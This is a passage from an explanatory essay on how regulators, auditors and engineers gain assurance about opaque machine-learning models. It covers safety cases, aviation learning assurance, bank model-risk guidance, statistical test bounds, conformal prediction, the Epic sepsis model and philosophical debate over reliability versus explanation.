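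A manufacturer can give the FDA a plan for future changes to a device, then make those changes without a new application. Manufacturers reported having such a plan for only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024, so hospitals usually can't tell from a device's summary which updates to expect.

### Checking records from outside

The people who write a record usually benefit if it looks good. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card is only as reliable as its authors, and that no standard format is likely to prevent misleading cards in the near future. Gebru and colleagues likewise say that a datasheet isn't proof of what a dataset contains, and that a frank datasheet can expose a company to legal risk, which gives the company a strong incentive to be vague.

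Public scores create incentives. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and discussed them with the researchers scored much higher. These companies may be more open, or they may put more work into the form. The five large American developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. The index also measures disclosure, so a company can earn credit for publishing a test, or lose it by keeping one secret, regardless of the results.

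An independent audit can settle some of these doubts. Suppose an auditor withholds the outcomes of the lender's 2024 loans and gives the lender's analysts only the applications. The analysts submit their predictions, and the auditor compares them with the outcomes. The lender can't tune its model to those outcomes, drop an unfavourable test or change the pass mark afterwards. The auditor needs a secure copy of the data and a few days' work, but nobody has to understand the model's trees. An outside organisation could test a language model in the same way with unpublished questions, which would avoid overlap with the training data.

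Regulators can demand access that a private auditor has to negotiate. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep documents. It can also require access to the AI system and bring in independent experts. A company that supplies false or misleading information can be fined, and one that refuses to cooperate may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. With some exceptions, these powers cover very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying language model.

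A national authority would oversee the lender's trees. The amendment also clarifies that public bodies enforcing equality law request documentation from that authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary and pass it on without undue delay. An equality body that suspected the lender of discrimination could therefore read the signed test report, and the authority could run the model again on the same 6,000 loans to check whether the results matched.

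## How testing stands in for understanding

If an authority reruns the lender's trees on the same 6,000 loans and gets the same results, it has confirmed the test report, but it still has to decide whether those results justify letting the model refuse applicants. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants have long faced the same question about systems too complex to check completely. They look for assurance, which means justified confidence, based on recorded evidence, that a system meets its stated requirements. A model card or an Annex IV file can supply the evidence, but someone still has to make the case that the model meets its requirements.

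### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each. It also states the assumptions behind the claims. Critics can then challenge a particular step. For example, if the lender claimed that its past loans resemble today's applications, a reviewer could point to the 9,000 refused applicants missing from the file.

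The University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building such an argument alongside the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method's six stages for a network that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images.

**1. Scope.** A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed, so safety engineers first decide how many misses are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then account for the camera's frame rate and the car's stopping distance, and set three requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

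**2. Requirements for the model.** Engineers translate the safety requirements into measurable requirements for the network. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed signs, false alarms and misplaced boxes. The network must maintain this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a system can meet its targets and still behave in unintended ways if engineers rely too much on a single measure. Combining three safety requirements into one score carries that risk, so Paterson and colleagues want proof that a network with a score of 0.90 also meets each of the three.

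**3. Data.** The images have to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example they come from Germany, so developers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add artificial ones. They divide the data into separate sets for development, their own tests and final verification. The developers never see the verification set, because they could otherwise train the network to get those images right without fixing the general weakness behind the errors.

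Developers log each choice they make during training and the reason for it. Training produces many networks that meet the requirements, and the developers have to justify picking one, for instance by weighing missed signs against false alarms. Few lenders would record why they chose one model over others that were equally accurate.

In verification, people independent of the developers try to make the network fail. They collect difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, and add artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90. If that takes more fog than the car should ever encounter, the network meets the requirement. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the network's answer. But these proofs are too slow for many industrial networks, and proofs about small changes to each pixel give little assurance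 that the network will work in rain.

At deployment, engineers test the network inside the car, and then have the car check its own operating conditions. If they verified the network only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to a driver at dusk. They also design the car to tolerate errors. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian for a few frames, the car can ignore the gap, because a pedestrian can't vanish for a fifth of a second.

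No stage requires anyone to understand the network's weights, but the argument depends heavily on the engineers' lists. If nobody thought of a stop sign lying on the back of a lorry, the network could pass in all 1,728 combinations and still brake for one on a motorway. The safety case also relies on the stated assumption that the first stage found the right requirements, which other engineers have to establish separately.

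A reviewer could accept the lender's data as complete for most applicants, but not for applicants like the one refused, who are rare in the training file. The lender would have to send such cases to an officer or collect more data.

Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for conventional models trained on labelled examples, not for large language models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader argument about the safety of a whole AI system.

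### From tracing code to assuring learning

Aviation gives the clearest example of the understanding that testing has to replace. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers of conventional flight software must connect every function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. If a requirement is to warn the crew when the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up, a reviewer can trace it to the lines of code that check the altitude and wheels, and from there to the tests. The reviewer can also work backwards to find code that matches no requirement, which shouldn't be there, and code that no test has run, which indicates a missing test or an unwanted function.

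Training breaks the chain between requirements and code in both directions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour comes from examples instead of written requirements, and that nobody can match a requirement to particular weights. The check for untested code also stops working, because every unit in a neural network takes part in every calculation and a single test can therefore "cover" 100% of the network.

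The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) reported that when the agency introduced the idea, it said the main challenge was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new data from real operations. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency's later definition, which covers all the planned steps used to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements, generalise to new cases and be robust. The table compares the new checks with the old ones.

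| Conventional flight software | Learned model |
|---|---|
| Written requirements describe the behaviour | Written requirements, plus an operational domain that the data must represent |
| Every line of code traces to a requirement | Every version of the model traces to its data and training run |
| Tests run all the code | Tests cover the operational domain |
| The compiled program does what the code specifies | The model on the aircraft behaves like the one the developers trained |

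The operational domain is the set of conditions under which the model is meant to work and for which its developers have tested it. For a camera that finds runways, it might specify the distance, angle, weather and type of runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the operational domain as a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data, and as a key part of the developer's argument.

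EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may do on new cases. The simplest such limit needs no knowledge of the model. If n test cases are independent draws from the operational domain, and nobody used them to train or choose the model, then

chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Developers need about 15,000 test cases to be 95% confident that a model's true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. The lender's 6,000 test loans would give a margin of 1.6 points. Robustness needs separate tests, because a model with a low average error may still fail when a sensor is noisy or the weather is unusual.

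Learning assurance doesn't remove the need for explanations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects engineers to be able to investigate a model's behaviour and pilots to be able to interpret its outputs. Where full insight isn't possible, the agency expects extra safety measures. EASA lists "limits to human comprehension" among the challenges its guidance has to address.

### How far aviation regulators will go

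Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could do, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept learned models only at level C or below, and only if they stop learning before they enter service. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has started at level D, where it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot can ignore the recommendations.

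The two regulators disagree about what counts as the best evidence. The FAA worries that the planned industry standard, ED-324, focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. The agency wants measurements of the model, including its expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behaviour outside the operational domain. The worry is reasonable, since a careful team can follow every step and still produce a bad model. But the measurements are reliable only if the data behind them is good, and a regulator has to look at the process to judge the data.

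European rules are still in draft. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. It leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

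In June 2026, the agency also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, the guidance it is building the rules on. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. At that level, there may be nobody on board who can correct a mistake, so the evidence from before the flight matters more.

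SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies writing ED-324, had aimed for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects the supporting documents in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. Until the rules and the standard are ready, EASA can use its concept paper to set conditions for individual projects. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) advises other countries' regulators to ask applicants, among other things, what the system should not be used for and whether the tests include abnormal conditions.

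### Model risk in banking

Banks have relied on similar evidence since well before the current wave of machine learning. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, asked banks to have models validated by people with enough independence, skill and authority to force changes. Regulators call this "effective challenge". In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Two other federal bank regulators issued the same text.

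Under SR 26-2, validators examine whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. For the lender's trees, the comparison with outcomes would reveal the overestimate for people new in their jobs.

The first part is harder for a learned model. A validator can ask whether economic theory supports adding late payments to a regression, but no theory predicts the thresholds in the 200th tree. The regulators accept this and say that evaluating theoretical construction may matter for some models, while for others, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical".

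Attributions can mislead, as tests of SHAP have shown. A benchmark can reveal that the trees are more accurate than the regression overall, but two models with similar accuracy may still make different predictions for many applicants. The validators would learn more by checking which model was right on the loans where the predictions differed.

SR 26-2 is also limited in force and scope. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender scored applications with boosted trees and had a language model read the applicants' letters, the guidance would cover the trees but not the language model, which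 is much harder to understand. The lender would have to decide for itself what controls the language model needs.

Canada's Guideline E-23 has a wider scope. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions of every size, including insurers, and it covers AI and machine-learning models with no exception for generative AI. An institution rates each model's risk and sets the amount of checking accordingly. A Canadian bank would therefore have to bring the letter-reading model into the same system as its tree-based models. The bank would also be responsible for finding a good way to validate the letter-reading model, which the guideline can't supply.

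### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. With one failure in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If they retrain the model to fix the failure, they have to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

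For the most serious failures, aviation authorities ask for a rate below about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

Manufacturers don't demonstrate it that way for conventional systems either; they rely on traced requirements and redundancy. Two independent units that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But two copies of one neural network will make the same mistake on the same image, and two networks trained on the same data may share many mistakes. Training also removes the tracing of requirements, and tests can't replace it at levels A and B, so excluding those levels is easy to defend.

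The 3/n rule also fails if the trials aren't independent. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in about six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 180 frames in that time. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. 3,000 frames without a miss may come from only 17 signs, and 17 independent trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 16%.

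### Conformal prediction

A test can also show users how uncertain a single prediction is. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns any model's output into a set of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one.

The lender would set aside 999 past loans that it hadn't used for training and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a borrower a 10% chance of default, the score is 0.1 if the borrower repaid and 0.9 if the borrower defaulted. To be right 95% of the time, the lender sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest. If this is 0.80, the set for each new applicant includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

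The average applicant has a 5.2% chance of default, so the prediction set contains only "repay". The refused applicant has a 62% chance of default and a 38% chance of repayment, so the set contains both, and the lender can tell an officer that the model can't rule out either outcome at this level of confidence.

The guarantee holds for any model, however opaque or inaccurate. If the new applicant is the same kind of case as the 999 borrowers, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. An inaccurate model produces more sets that contain both answers.

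The important assumption is that the new cases are the same kind as the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. The lender's loans all predate the current applications, and officers had approved every one of them. If a recession begins or the lender starts accepting different people, the 95% no longer holds, and the method itself gives no warning.

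The 95% is also an average over all borrowers. If 9% of borrowers default and all the wrong sets belong to defaulters, the method misses more than half of the defaulters and still meets the 95% guarantee. The lender can largely fix this by calculating separate thresholds for borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who repaid, if it has enough of each.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the health-records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

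Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of those with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the two groups defined sepsis and when they measured the predictions. A model looks better if alerts count as successes even when doctors have already begun to treat the patient. Hospitals also differ in their patients and in what they record. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

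Epic's model was a logistic regression, a classical method, but its results still didn't carry over to other hospitals. The hospitals that bought it couldn't examine it properly because Epic kept the details private. A hospital could have found the problem without knowing the coefficients by running the model on its own patients for a few months without showing staff the alerts. Each hospital is in effect a new operational domain, so evidence from elsewhere is at best a reason to start testing the model there.

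### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think good evidence of this kind should be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that hospitals should prioritise careful validation for a specific task over explainability.

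The comparison with drugs is only partly convincing. Aspirin acts on body chemistry that patients in different hospitals share. A prediction model also depends on local practices, such as when nurses take blood samples, so its performance can change even when the patients' bodies haven't changed. London could fairly reply that this calls for more frequent tests rather than explanations.

The pneumonia models are a harder case for London's argument, because they scored better on held-out patients by rating people with asthma as low-risk. Testing the decision itself would have exposed the danger, but it would have meant sending asthmatic patients home to see how many died. The researchers avoided that by reading a model, which shows that understanding can provide evidence when the only decisive test is unethical.

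Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma generalize the argument from reliability in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people are justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it usually gives correct results, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of such reliability includes validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgment. They also argue that transparency tools don't remove the need for trust, because people must also trust the algorithm that explains a black box. This argument is strong against post-hoc explanations but weaker against Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models from the start, because those models need no second algorithm to explain them.

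A model's reliability also depends on which group of cases it is measured on. Across all the lender's test loans, the average prediction was close to the actual default rate, but it was too high for people new in their jobs. For people with both late payments and high utilisation, the lender has too few loans to judge. The refused applicant belongs to all three groups, so "the model is reliable" could be true, false or unknown in this case, depending on the group used. Choosing the relevant group requires some idea of what affects the prediction, which is a modest form of understanding.

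In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and co-authors question why algorithms should have to meet a higher standard of explanation than people, and argue that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can't report what happened in their brain, and the reasons people give for their choices are sometimes invented afterwards. Society accepts explanations of human decisions in terms of reasons and beliefs, and Zerilli and co-authors think it should ask for the same sort of explanation from an algorithm, not a description of its internal workings.

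This is a good objection to anyone who would reject a model because nobody can follow its 300 trees. But there are grounds for holding machines to a higher standard in some situations, as Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in a 2022 reply. One difference is scale, since a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants that officer handles, while a faulty model applies the same faults to every applicant. A model is also easier to check. An officer asked to decide the same case again with the late payments removed would remember the first decision, but the lender can rerun its trees on the changed case in less than a second.

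Testing doesn't settle what the lender owes the applicant. Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that reliability justifies believing an output but isn't enough to justify acting on it. A cancer model may correctly identify the treatment with the best chance of survival, while the patient would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch made the related objection in 2021 that doctors who can't say why a model recommends a treatment can't give patients the information they need to take part in the decision.

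In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases the objection on people's need to know roughly which rules an institution applies, so that they can look after their own interests by planning around those rules and challenging mistakes. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the refused applicant that its model is right about 91% of applicants. It could tell every other applicant the same thing, including those it refused because of somebody else's late payments, so the applicant can't tell from this figure whether they are among the 9% it gets wrong.

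The objection is stronger in lending than in much of medicine. A patient and a doctor usually both want the most accurate diagnosis, so evidence that a model is accurate gives the patient a reason to accept it. A lender can profit from a model that is right on average even if it wrongly refuses some good customers, who are harmed and gain nothing from the model. Test results can show that the lender was reasonable to adopt the model, but to justify a particular refusal, the lender also has to give the customer reasons they can check.
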